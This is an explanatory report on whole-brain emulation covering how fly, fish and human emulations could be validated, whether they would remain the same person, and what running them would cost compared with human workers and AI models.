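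The researchers then repeated the search and told the AI system which connections existed, but not how strong they were or whether they excited or inhibited. This time the best program recovered the right pattern of excitation and inhibition. Its error in estimating how units affected one another was more than 30 times smaller, and it performed far better on the fourth pattern.

This is encouraging for emulations built from connectomes, but the test was easier than it would be with a real fish. The simulated fish had only 36 units, all of them visible, and the wiring diagram contained no mistakes. A real fish has thousands of times as many neurons, and recordings of them are noisy and incomplete.

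The same experiment showed that a correct model can fail a prediction test. When the researchers withheld the visual input, simZFish's own circuit predicted its activity worse than the simple average did, because the circuit's activity dies away without input. A test must therefore give an emulation the same sensory input the animal received. Because neural circuits can be chaotic, a longer test should compare patterns of activity rather than exact values.

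Real animals with quite different neurons and synapses can also produce much the same rhythm, as a reviewer of *The digital sphinx* noted, citing the neuroscientist Eve Marder's work on crabs and lobsters. A generic emulation therefore doesn't need a single correct set of parameters, but it must react as an animal would when conditions change.

### Perturbations, new situations and learning

Perturbation tests address the problem directly, as long as the same perturbations weren't used to fit the model. Shiu and colleagues' fly model has passed such tests for feeding and grooming. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a newer one. Gizem Özdil and colleagues used a connectome-based model to identify 10 types of neuron that probably coordinate grooming. The model predicted that activating a particular inhibitory type would stop a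 fly grooming, and activating it in live flies stopped them almost immediately.

Such results apply only to the neurons tested. Silencing one cell may also change nothing in the animal because other cells take over. The model may correctly predict no change, but a model with the wrong circuit might predict the same. Silencing cells in combination would reveal more, but the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable.

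Testing an emulation in new situations takes less work because observers don't have to reach individual cells. Lueckmann and colleagues recommend that modellers judge models mainly by their performance on unfamiliar stimuli or perturbations. Observers should compare the emulation's behaviour with what the animal does, including its mistakes. Flies keep bumping into windows, so a fly emulation that found its way around the glass would be less faithful, even though it navigated better.

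A frozen emulation could pass all of these tests if each one was short. Learning tests would detect this, and the zebrafish recording already contains two simple ones. In one condition, the experimenters changed how strongly the scene responded to swimming, and the fish adjusted its effort. In another, swimming had no effect for 15 minutes, which makes larvae give up. Mu and colleagues reported in 2019 that glia, which are non-neuronal cells, help cause larvae to give up, so an emulation that contains only neurons might keep swimming.

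In longer tests, experimenters could train real animals and the emulation on the same schedule and compare how fast they learn, how long they remember and what they apply to new cases. The animal whose brain supplied the map is dead by then, so researchers must compare the emulation with its relatives or with recordings made while it was alive. Those substitutes are acceptable for a generic fly but much less so for a particular person. A week-long test also can't show whether the emulation would drift over a year.

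### The fly that played Doom

In September 2026, within days of the release of the male fly's connectome, programmers connected it to video games. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) describes how Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, used it to play the shooting game Doom. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons in the model, and software maps the resulting activity to the game's controls. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells of a type that signals punishment in real flies. Wormuth asked whether the fly would learn to survive. To learn, the model would need a rule for how dopamine changes its connections, which a connectome doesn't contain. The model hadn't yet shown learning when TechSpot wrote about the project.

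Video game demonstrations of simulated flies combine the fly's wiring with rules that people designed, according to Huxiu, a Chinese technology site. Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, connected a map of that wiring to Minecraft, where the simulated fly can fly around, groom and look for food. In a similar project with Super Mario 64, Mario kept flying into a wall. Another programmer's fly played Beat Saber, in which players slice blocks in time to music.

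In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) examined the projects whose code he could find and concluded that most don't show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber programmer had said that the system was overtrained on one track and didn't work on others. The system also made little use of its visual input. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or trained through the connectome itself, and Mineault considers the connectome "beside the point" in those cases.

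The reason is easiest to see in a simple readout, which multiplies each neuron's activity *r_i* by a trained weight *v_i* and adds up the results to choose a move *y*:

*y(t) = Σ_i v_i·r_i(t)*

Suppose a track lasts three minutes and needs ten decisions a second. The readout then has to produce 1,800 correct values, and with about 166,000 neurons it has about 166,000 weights to adjust. As long as the neurons' activity varies enough from moment to moment, some set of weights will produce any sequence of moves exactly. The network only has to be busy and varied, and a random network would probably do. Such a readout has memorised the track, which is why it fails on the next one. (This is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the Beat Saber program.)

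A trained input layer can also compute the enemy's location from the screen, in which case the connectome only transmits the result.

Training isn't always a flaw, though. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* noted that modellers defend training as a substitute for the tuning that happens as an animal develops. Eon's model of the fly's visual pathways came from Lappalainen and colleagues, who trained it to detect motion and found that many of its neurons then responded like those of real flies. This counted as evidence because they hadn't trained the model to produce those responses. If a model was trained to win at Beat Saber, however, its winning isn't evidence for the connectome.

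### Controls that would expose a trained readout

Another reviewer of *The digital sphinx* asked how Brunton's team could have known that the model was meaningless if they hadn't built it that way. They probably couldn't have known from its output alone. They would have needed to compare the model with versions in which the connectome's contribution was missing or wrong.

The standard comparison is a model with shuffled wiring, which keeps the same neurons and the same number of connections but scrambles which neuron connects to which. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, quoted in The Transmitter, wants modellers to ask whether "a randomly connected connectome" could produce the same behaviours. The reviewers also suggested replacing the worm's brain with another simple system that changes over time.

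A readout trained on the real map will fail on a shuffled one simply because the signals have moved, so the programmer has to retrain it for each shuffled version with as much effort as went into the original. The shuffled network also needs a similar overall level of activity, since a silent network would lose whatever its wiring. If the shuffled fly plays as well as the unshuffled one, the game doesn't test the wiring, and the demonstration provides no evidence for the brain model, though the model could still be right.

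Removing neurons is a more specific check. Real flies need certain cells to see motion, so silencing those cells in the model should worsen its play, while silencing taste neurons should not. The extreme version removes the whole connectome and connects the input directly to the readout. Blanking the screen is a simpler test that doesn't require examining neurons. If the Beat Saber fly kept slicing blocks it couldn't see, its play would not depend on vision.

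An untrained readout rules out the main alternative explanation for an emulation's behavior, which is that training the readout produced it. The programmer uses experiments on living flies to decide in advance which output neurons mean "turn left" or "speed up", and then doesn't change those assignments. Eon's fly partly met this standard, because its team chose the links between brain and body by hand. But people can also tune a system by hand until the video looks right, so programmers need to record their choices before the first run. According to Mineault, getting a full loop to work through an intact connectome is still a research problem.

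### What an outsider would need to see

An observer without a laboratory can check whether the developers set up the test fairly, but not how a real fly responds when a neuron is silenced.

The most useful document would be a complete list of what the developers fitted, by hand or by training, and which data they used. Without it, observers can't tell whether a result is a prediction or a reproduction of the data used for fitting. The game programmers disclosed their work fairly well. Wormuth published the Doom code, and Mineault could criticise several projects because their code was available. Srinivas Turaga, by contrast, doubted Eon's fly partly because the company hadn't published exactly how it built the model.

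The developers should also freeze the model before an independent group chooses the perturbations and new situations to test. That group could collect the model's predictions before having another laboratory run the experiments on animals. Researchers who predict protein structures have held blind contests of this kind since 1994. ZAPBench isn't blind, because its test data are public and developers can keep adjusting their models until the score improves.

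Such a test could be fairly small. If a model correctly predicted the outcomes of 59 randomly chosen perturbations in a row, its true error rate would probably be below 5 percent, because a model with a higher error rate would do that less than one time in twenty. However, most perturbations have no visible effect. At the rate in Shiu and colleagues' screen, only about eight of the 59 would have one, and the testers should report the results for those separately.

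To judge an emulation's score, an outsider also needs to see how the simple baselines and the shuffled networks scored on the same tests, and how well one real animal predicts another. If two flies from the same strain agree on 90 percent of trials, a generic emulation that agrees with flies on 88 percent is excellent, but one that agrees on 70 percent is not, even if it looks convincing on video.

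No animal model has undergone all of these tests. Shiu and colleagues' model comes closest, with experiments on living flies and a shuffled control, but the same team made the predictions and ran most of the experiments, and the model is frozen, so it can't be tested for learning. Blind perturbation trials on flies seem the best place to start, because the genetic tools exist, the animals are cheap, and anyone can download the connectome.

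## How could anyone verify the emulation of a particular person?

Unlike an emulated fly, a human emulation could answer questions. Testers could ask it about the person's childhood, set it an exam or let it chat with the person's sister. This evidence would be the easiest to collect but also the easiest to fake, because conversation is what language models imitate best.

Because the scan destroys the brain, testers have to record beforehand whatever they want to compare with the emulation. Other people can't stand in for the original, since memories, character and skills differ from person to person.

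Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a "personalized Turing test", which an emulation passes if people who know the original person can't tell its answers from that person's. No one has emulated a person yet, but researchers have run similar tests on language models, and the results show which tests an imitation can pass.

### What friends can tell

Seeming human is no longer good evidence that a system emulates a person, because language models can seem human too. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games in Finnish in which judges tried to tell a language model from a person. In the end, the judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

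Passing as a particular person is harder than passing as human. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 people hold three-minute text chats with either someone they knew or a model imitating that person. Participants mistook the best imitation, a small model trained on the person's messages, for the real person in 44 percent of chats. They recognized the real person in only 71 percent. Even friends and siblings struggled to tell the two apart if they seldom texted the person.

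Questions about recent events or local conditions reliably exposed these models, but they wouldn't help verify an emulation. A language model with web search could answer them, and a newly started emulation would know nothing that happened after its scan.

A test of whether an imitation matches a particular person needs judges who know that person. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested imitations of one volunteer using ten years of the volunteer's private messages. Judges ranked several replies to the same question, one of which was the volunteer's own. Five strangers who had read a short profile preferred the best imitation to the real replies, while seven acquaintances ranked the real replies first most often.

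Convincing a person's friends may not be enough to verify an emulation. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an imitation of one of its authors that used an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. Twenty of his friends each chatted with him and the imitation at the same time, and 13 picked the real man. That result is compatible with guessing, but also with friends being right 80 percent of the time. If their true success rate is 65 percent, it would take about 85 rounds to show reliably that they do better than chance.

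In a version with only humans, players picked the real person over an impersonating friend in 17 of 30 rounds, which is also consistent with guessing. A ten-minute text chat on a set topic may be a poor way to recognise anybody.

All these imitations used small or outdated models, so current models would probably do better. Friends' approval of an emulation is therefore weak evidence unless the same friends reliably reject a language model trained on the person's writings. The language model serves as a control, as shuffled wiring does in a test of a fly emulation.

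### Memories that nobody wrote down

Wellyanto and colleagues barred questions such as what one friend had given another for a birthday, because they would make the game trivial. Someone testing an emulation would want to ask such questions. One friend recognised the real man when he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been for a bachelor party. The imitation had access to the same exchange but didn't respond to it. *TwinVoice* (2025) also found that models were weaker at recalling memories and capturing a person's tone than at matching vocabulary and opinions.

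Better search through old messages could fix this for memories that someone recorded. For unrecorded memories, there is a limit that no improvement in AI can remove. Let *W* be everything the model has about the person, and *m* a possible answer:

*P(correct) ≤ max over m of P(m | W)*

Unrecorded memories are the best way to tell an emulation from an imitation. A good enough model trained on a person's records can learn their style, opinions and many of their skills from what they wrote. But when asked about a memory that was never recorded, it can at best choose the answer that the records make most likely.

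In one possible test, the person could give an independent custodian questions and answers about a few dozen memories that they have never written down or told anyone, some weeks before the scan. The custodian drops any question that relatives, or a language model trained on the person's writings, can answer. Just before the scan, the person answers the remaining questions again, to show how consistent their memory is. The emulation should reproduce what the person remembered, including any mistakes. A guesser with a one-in-four chance of getting each question right would have about a four-in-a-million chance of getting at least 15 out of 20.

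The custodian should add questions about events that never happened. An imitation, like the diary-trained model described earlier, may invent an answer where the person would have reported no memory.

Passing would show that the scan had captured some stored memories, but not that it had captured all of them. Linssen and Koene point out that tracing software misses some synapses, which could erase or distort memories. A few dozen questions could easily miss these gaps. Writing a memory down also rehearses it, so the tested memories may be stronger than the rest. A frozen emulation could also pass, because the test requires no new learning.

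The test would also stop being good evidence if someone learned to read memories directly from a scan, because they could then give those memories to a language model. That is still a long way off. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a much more modest project to upload the simplest possible set of neurons and check that it had kept a memory. The project won $2,000 to pay for writing the experimental plan.

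### Skills and character

Linssen and Koene list dozens of standard tests that an emulation could take, covering memory, planning, language, movement and the person's own field of expertise. The emulation should perform as the original person would, even where that means scoring poorly, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

People perform differently from one day to the next, so testers also need to know how much the person varies. *Ultra-brief Assessment of Working Memory Capacity* found that about half the variance in a combined working-memory score came from changes within each person over time. *Within-Individual Variation in Cognitive Performance Is Not Noise* argues that such variation is a meaningful part of a person's ability. The emulation should therefore reproduce the person's variation as well as their average, and measuring both takes many sessions before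 the scan.

Language models are good at predicting how a particular person will answer a questionnaire. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They then had a model predict each person's answers to other questions, and compared its accuracy with how consistently people repeated their own answers two weeks later.

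| Measure | Model given only demographics | Model given interview and surveys | The same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social survey answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Personality traits (correlation) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Economic games (average error) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The survey result is less impressive than it looks, because always giving the most common answer would score 59.3 percent. The model closed about two-thirds of the gap between that score and the person's own consistency. In the economic games, where people played for real money, the interviews and surveys didn't help. Choices with something at stake may therefore be a better test than opinions. Park and colleagues also found that the simulations repeated themselves much more consistently than people do, so measuring variation could catch some imitations, at least until developers add the right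 amount of randomness.

An imitation can have high average accuracy and still fail to capture the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found that models often achieved a low average error on personality questionnaires by staying close to what people in general would answer. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that imitations built from more than 500 answers per person reached about 88 percent of people's own retest accuracy. But Wellyanto and colleagues report that when *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested imitations built from the same data on 164 other outcomes, their correlation with the originals was only 0.20. Testers should therefore concentrate on traits where the person is unusual, and check that the emulation resembles its original more than it resembles other people.

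### Would it stay the same person?

An emulation could pass all these tests on its first day and still drift from the original over the next year if its update rules were slightly wrong.

Linssen and Koene conclude that modelling errors too subtle to notice individually could have large effects in combination. The evidence comes from the effects of drugs and lost sleep, and from genetics. They cite common variants of COMT, a gene whose enzyme breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. People with different variants tend to differ in working memory. Hundreds of other places in the genome are each weakly associated with intelligence.

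One reply is that some drugs also change moment-to-moment signalling. Another is that people with different COMT variants function well, which suggests that brains tolerate some variation in their chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might also function well, although that wouldn't make it the same person.

If the error is about as small as a drug's effect, the emulation is arguably still the same person, just as a friend who takes antidepressants is. But people can usually stop taking a drug, while a wrong update rule acts for as long as the emulation runs and could push it into states that no biological brain reaches. If operators noticed the problem, they could correct the rules and restart from a saved copy, but the emulation would lose everything it had experienced since that copy was made.

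Drift in an emulation is hard to notice because the original person would also have changed over the same period. Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body would itself alter someone's personality and goals, so they suggest running the first tests immediately after the upload. Early tests help separate copying errors from later adjustment, but only repeated tests over months or years can detect drift.

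Asking the emulation whether it has changed isn't enough. *Stable Personas* (2026) found that language models playing a character kept describing themselves the same way throughout a conversation, while observers saw the character fade. An emulation might likewise change while sincerely reporting that it hadn't. Testers should also check that the emulation changes as a person normally would, because a language model that never learns could look steadier than any real person.

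Researchers could study drift without the original by giving several copies slightly different update rules and putting them all through the same experiences. They would also need a control group of copies with identical rules, because noise alone would cause some divergence. If changing the rules added little to the divergence, errors of that size in the rules would probably be harmless.

### Standards, and what providers might hide

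Linssen and Koene want a minimum set of standard tests for human emulations. Some would verify that the software solves its equations accurately, and others would validate the equations against the brain. For example, a simulation whose time steps are too long can make neurons fire in artificial synchrony. Shorter steps remove the problem, but halving the step typically doubles the computation. They consider even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient".

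The field is still far from such a standard. Koene called for better metrics and validation data at the 2023 workshop, and Carboncopies' *Where We Go From Here* lists validation against better success criteria among its priorities, but neither gives a pass mark that a regulator could enforce.

Verification would matter more once companies sold emulation as a service. Linssen and Koene expect competing providers to offer different levels of fidelity at different prices, and warn that specialised hardware could make it hard for an emulation to switch providers. They want it to be clear who is liable for defects in the original upload and for damage from running an emulation too long at low fidelity.

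A provider would probably have reason to hide how coarse its simulation's time steps were, how many uploads had failed and how its emulations scored after a year. It could even patch a poor emulation with a language model trained on the customer's emails, and the relatives might never notice.

The customer would struggle to complain about a bad emulation. The original is dead, and the emulation depends on the provider to keep it running and may not know what it has forgotten. An independent auditor would therefore need to inspect the running software, hold the sealed memories and see the results of every upload, including failures.

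### Fidelity for work and fidelity for survival

An employer can skip most of this verification and test an emulated accountant's competence by giving it some accounts to do and checking the results. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, defined success by whether an emulation could fill a social role, to set aside questions of consciousness.

Someone deciding whether to be scanned needs to know much more. Sandberg and Bostrom count personal identity as preserved if the original could rationally care about the emulation's future as their own.

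| Property | For an employer | For the person being scanned |
|---|---|---|
| Works well | Enough for most jobs | Not enough |
| Keeps private memories | Rarely matters | Essential |
| Keeps the same character | Matters if it affects the work | Essential |
| Doesn't drift | Useful, but a saved copy can replace it | Essential, because a restart erases experience |
| Is conscious | Makes no difference to measured output | Probably decisive |

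The person also has to decide with less evidence than an employer, who can try out an emulation and dismiss it. Nobody can test their own emulation before the scan that destroys their brain, so they can only look at how other people's turned out. Even if 50 earlier emulations had all passed, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6 percent. Someone about to die might reasonably accept that risk, or a much larger one, but a healthy person probably shouldn't. Emulations could therefore be good enough to employ well before people could count on them for survival.

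### Why behaviour can't settle consciousness

A faithful emulation of a conscious person would say it was conscious, as the original would have, but so might a language model trained on that person's writings. Linssen and Koene mention functional tests from consciousness research, such as whether a subject understands a film clip. But using these tests on a computer assumes that the abilities that accompany experience in humans also do so in software, which is the point in dispute.

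Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system's parts interact, whatever the parts are made of. On this view, a sufficiently accurate emulation would be conscious. Sandberg and Bostrom assume something similar in their criterion for emulating a mind, and think that apparent success would be persuasive evidence for this assumption. A sceptic would reply that the apparent success consists only of behaviour.

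In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) proposes that models trained only to predict brain activity and behaviour could be conscious without copying the brain's mechanisms. One of his arguments is that experiences don't need their usual causes, since surgeons can produce emotions, images and even an urge to act by stimulating the brain electrically. This is weak support for his proposal, because the stimulation acts on a living brain whose own mechanisms then produce the experience.

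Others think consciousness depends on the physical system. The philosopher John Searle argued that simulating a brain no more produces a mind than simulating a rainstorm makes anyone wet. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties consciousness to the causal structure of the hardware. It implies that a conventional digital computer would have almost no consciousness, however accurate the emulation. Under this theory, moving the emulation to brain-like hardware might make it conscious without changing anything it said.

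Personal identity would remain uncertain even if everyone agreed that the emulation was conscious. A provider could start two copies from one scan. Both would remember being the original and pass the same memory tests, but they would be two separate people from then on.

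## What would it cost to run an emulated brain?

Copying an emulation would cost almost nothing, but every copy would need hardware to run on. At 2026 prices, that hardware would cost up to about $2 an hour for a fly, tens of dollars for a mouse and tens of thousands for a human. The human figure is the least certain, because it depends on how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second.

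### From synapses to dollars

An emulation needs both computation and memory. Engineers measure computation in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a machine does each second. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ of them and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸. The memory has to hold the current state of every neuron and synapse where the processors can reach it quickly. If a customer rents identical chips, then

*cost per hour = p × max(C/c, M/m)*

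Here *C* and *M* are the computation and memory the emulation needs, *c* and *m* are what one chip provides, and *p* is the chip's hourly rent. The larger of *C*/*c* and *M*/*m* determines the number of chips, because a chip whose memory is full can't hold more of the brain, even if it has spare computing power.

The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that rents for about $2 an hour. It has 80 gigabytes of fast memory and does 67 trillion ordinary operations a second. Its peak speed is roughly 15 times higher for multiplying dense matrices, which is most of what an AI model does but very little of what a brain model does. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s, could run a human emulation, but they use the higher speed. At the lower speed, Colossus provides 6.7 exaFLOP/s, which is less than the roughly 10 exaFLOP/s their website lists as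 the requirement for a human brain.

They describe two human scenarios, both frozen emulations. One uses point neurons, while the other divides each neuron into five compartments and lets synapses strengthen or weaken for up to a few seconds.

| | Fly | Mouse | Human, point neurons | Human, five compartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 50 million | 100–200 billion | 170 trillion | 170 trillion |
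| Computation for the neurons alone | under 0.001 petaFLOP/s | 0.1 petaFLOP/s | 26 petaFLOP/s | 300 petaFLOP/s |
| Memory | about 1 gigabyte | 1–2 terabytes | about 1 petabyte | about 3 petabytes |
| H100s needed to hold it | 1 | 13–25 | 12,500 | 37,500 |
| Cost per hour | up to $2 | $26–50 | $25,000 | $75,000 |

Schons gives similar numbers, about 20 chips for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. An emulated fly brain would fill about 1 percent of an H100's memory, so dozens could share one chip.

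The mouse and human figures don't seem to match at first. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron, which gives the 0.1 petaFLOP/s in the table. Their five-compartment human model works out at about 160 million FLOP/s per neuron, at least 40 times as much, although human neurons aren't 40 times as complicated.

The likely explanation is that the mouse figure leaves out the synapses. A five-compartment neuron takes about 3.5 million FLOP/s, close to the top of the mouse range. Each synapse adds 80,000, so the roughly 2,000 synapses on a human neuron add 160 million. On their website, Zanichelli and colleagues put the mouse at 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s, which is roughly the total with synapses included. The memory figures are the same in both places and apparently already include synapses.

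With synapses included, emulating a mouse brain takes 75 to 150 H100s for computation, several times as many as it needs for memory. The table's lower prices assume software that skips most of this computation. A conventional simulation updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although a typical cortical neuron spikes only a few times a second. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how the synapse's state has changed since the last spike. Each update takes about 100 operations, so a synapse that receives one spike a second needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000.

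Event-driven hardware exists at roughly the scale of a mouse brain. Hala Point, a brain-inspired computer at Sandia National Laboratories, holds 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. But Zanichelli and colleagues say that most software for ordinary chips still lacks event-driven features, and that tracking events could cancel the savings in a dense, busy network.

### Testing the human estimate

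*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* goes further and estimates the compute and memory needed for a human emulation that can learn. Without learning, the five-compartment scenario requires 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Learning roughly doubles both the compute and the memory, to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 5 petabytes, because the emulation has to store a record of each synapse's recent activity.

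The memo then applies three savings. Event-driven software cuts the computation 10- to 50-fold, but no further, because the neurons still need updating 10,000 times a second. Storing many of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces the memory to about 3.5 petabytes, and deleting the weakest synapses reduces it to 1 or 2 petabytes. With these savings, the emulation needs 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, with a central estimate of $40,000.

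The table recalculates how many H100s each limit would require at normal human speed.

| Limit | Conventional simulation | After all three savings |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 450,000 | 9,000 |
| Memory capacity | 60,000 | 25,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, at one spike a second | about 900,000 | 7,000–21,000 |

Memory capacity is indeed the tightest limit, though not by much. The memo estimates that computation would require 5,000 chips, but the correct figure is 9,000. The memo apparently counts the benefit of 16-bit numbers twice. This error doesn't affect the price, because memory determines how many chips are needed. However, the memo also rounds the number of chips needed to hold 2 petabytes down from 25,000 to 20,000. Correcting that raises the central estimate slightly, to $50,000 an hour.

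Deleting synapses is the most doubtful saving. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model still works after losing its weakest connections, and a particular person's memories might depend on some of them. Keeping every synapse and storing the learning records at full precision would take 4.5 petabytes of memory, or about $110,000 an hour. Estimates of the number of synapses in the human brain also range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and the cost of memory rises in proportion.

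Biological detail could affect the cost more than all of this. Zanichelli and colleagues say that some models might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. At 500 compartments instead of five, computation would become the limit again, and the emulation would need about 230,000 H100s, which would cost $460,000 an hour. Sandberg and Bostrom's old estimates, as listed in AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, rise from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons to 10²² for a detailed electrical model and 10²⁵ for one that includes the cell's metabolism. Even 10²² would take 150 million H100s, while the forecast the memo uses puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million by the end of 2026.

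Chips with more memory could lower the price, because in the central case the memory is full while more than half of the rented computing power sits idle. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes of memory and would be cheaper if it rents for less than 3.6 times the price of an H100. Buying may also be cheaper than renting. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of such machines at $600 million. Spread over five years, that is about $14,000 an hour before electricity and staff.

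### How fast could it think?

Speed affects the price of work, because an emulation that thinks five times as fast as a human does five hours' work for one hour's rent. The limit is about five times human speed, according to the memo. The software has to update the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each step can last 20 microseconds. Each chip takes about 11 microseconds to update its share of the neurons, which leaves about 9 for exchanging spikes. At ten times human speed, each step could last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for the update.

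Even five times human speed looks optimistic, because the 11-microsecond figure is based on every chip running at its theoretical peak. At half of that peak, the limit is about four times human speed, not counting the time the chips need to exchange spikes.

Memory bandwidth also limits speed. Spikes arrive at synapses scattered across memory, so the chips achieve only 10 to 30 percent of their peak bandwidth. For 20,000 chips, that is 6 to 18 petabytes a second. A pruned brain whose neurons spike once a second needs about 6 petabytes a second to run at human speed, so this hardware could run it at one to three times human speed. If the neurons spike three times a second, the emulation might run slower than a living person.

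Actual performance has been much worse. The Fudan simulation, despite its simplifications, ran 120 times slower than real time. Schons blames communication between the processors, which spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. At $2 an hour for each of the simulation's 14,000 processors, one simulated hour would have cost about $3.4 million.

Small networks are easier to speed up because fewer chips have to wait for one another. Senk (2026) reviews simulations of a small patch of cortex that became a standard test, and reports that several technologies ran it faster than real time within a few years. Emulated flies and perhaps mice could therefore run well above their natural speed long before emulated humans could.

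### When would an emulation cost no more than a worker?

If an emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run and works at one to five times human speed, the work a human would do in an hour costs $8,000 to $40,000. That is 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that the memo assumes for a senior professional. Hardware prices would have to halve 5.3 times to close a 40-fold gap and 7.6 times to close a 200-fold gap (log₂ of the gap).

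How long that takes depends on which part of the hardware limits the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give growth rates over the past two decades for computation, memory bandwidth and the links between chips. The rate for memory capacity below comes from comparing El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator, which had 10 terabytes of memory in 2004.

| Hardware | Time to double | Years to close a 40-fold gap | Years to close a 200-fold gap |
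|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 1.3 years | 7 | 10 |
| Memory capacity | 2.2 years | 12 | 17 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 years | 16 | 23 |
| Links between chips | 4.1 years | 22 | 32 |

These rates measure performance, not price, so the table is right only if a machine with twice the performance costs the same. Recent chips have often cost more than the ones they replaced, which would make the wait longer.

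Based on memory capacity, the most relevant row, break-even would come around 2038 to 2043, or about seven years later for a worker who costs $20 an hour. Schons's early date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and by then the cost would have halved ten times, from $40,000 to about $40. Running costs are therefore a serious obstacle mainly if AI leads to a human emulation within the next decade or so.

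Electricity also has to get cheaper, or chips more efficient. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts, which costs about $1,100 an hour at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. For a human emulation at normal speed, that electricity alone would cost more than five times the $200 wage. Progress could also stop too early, as it did in a fifth of Sandberg's scenarios.

The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen much faster than the price of hardware, but most of that fall wouldn't make emulations cheaper. AI developers can replace last year's model with a smaller one that does the same tasks. An emulation of a person with 170 trillion synapses can't be shrunk in this way, because its size depends on the brain it copies. Better simulation software can lower the cost, but the $40,000 estimate already includes the largest known saving. Improvements in AI chips would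 help only partly, because much of the gain has been in matrix multiplication, which brain models hardly use.

### Could a smaller network do the same job?

Several researchers think the brain's useful work takes far less computation than a detailed emulation. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating it. His central estimate was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which about 15 H100s could supply for $30 an hour. AI Impacts (2015, later updated) cites Eric Drexler, who compared AI systems with brain regions that do similar tasks and estimated less than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It also gives an estimate of 9 × 10¹⁵ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, based on how fast brains and computers pass messages. That range overlaps with the computation needed for an event-driven emulation.

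The lowest figures, though, are estimates of what it takes to match the brain's abilities, which a machine could do without copying anybody's brain. They also don't address the memory problem. The memo estimates that describing a synapse takes about 100 bits, or roughly 2 petabytes for a whole human brain. Identifying one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits, so the addresses alone, at one per synapse, would fill almost 10,000 H100s, at $20,000 an hour. Shorter addresses for nearby neurons would help, but a 200-fold saving would leave less than half a bit per synapse.

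To save that much, developers would probably have to train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, a method called distillation. According to the memo, this should be fairly cheap if they can train the network on each brain region's spikes separately, at least for copying the next few seconds of behaviour. Copying how someone's beliefs and memories change over months is much harder, because the original emulation may have to run through those months to generate the training data. A year of that at $40,000 an hour would cost $350 million. A company could recover the money by running many cheap copies, but only if the distilled version still behaved like the original in situations outside the training data.

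A distilled network would also be a simulation rather than an emulation. This might not matter to an employer, but it probably would to someone hoping to survive through emulation.

### Competing with AI

Emulated people would find it much harder to compete with AI than with human workers. The memo estimates that the 20,000 H100s needed to emulate one person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Each copy would cost $16 to $32 an hour. If future models need 100 chips each, the same hardware could still run 200 copies. As of late 2026, leading models can already do a great deal of professional work, including programming and research mathematics.

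The gap looks even larger for a single task. AI companies charge $10 to $30 per million tokens, the word fragments that a model writes, so a 2,000-word report costs a few cents. An emulated person who took three hours to write it would cost $120,000. A model may write far more while reasoning than appears in the final text, but even if it wrote 100 times as much, the report would cost less than $10.

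Foresight Institute lists a talk by Jacob Cannell, "The Economic Parity Challenge", at its 2023 workshop. Emulations would reach cost parity with human wages mostly through cheaper hardware. Parity with AI is harder because AI runs on the same hardware, so its cost falls too. If an emulation costs hundreds of times as much as an AI today, it would still cost hundreds of times as much after hardware prices halved ten times, and the ratio would grow if AI models also became more efficient.

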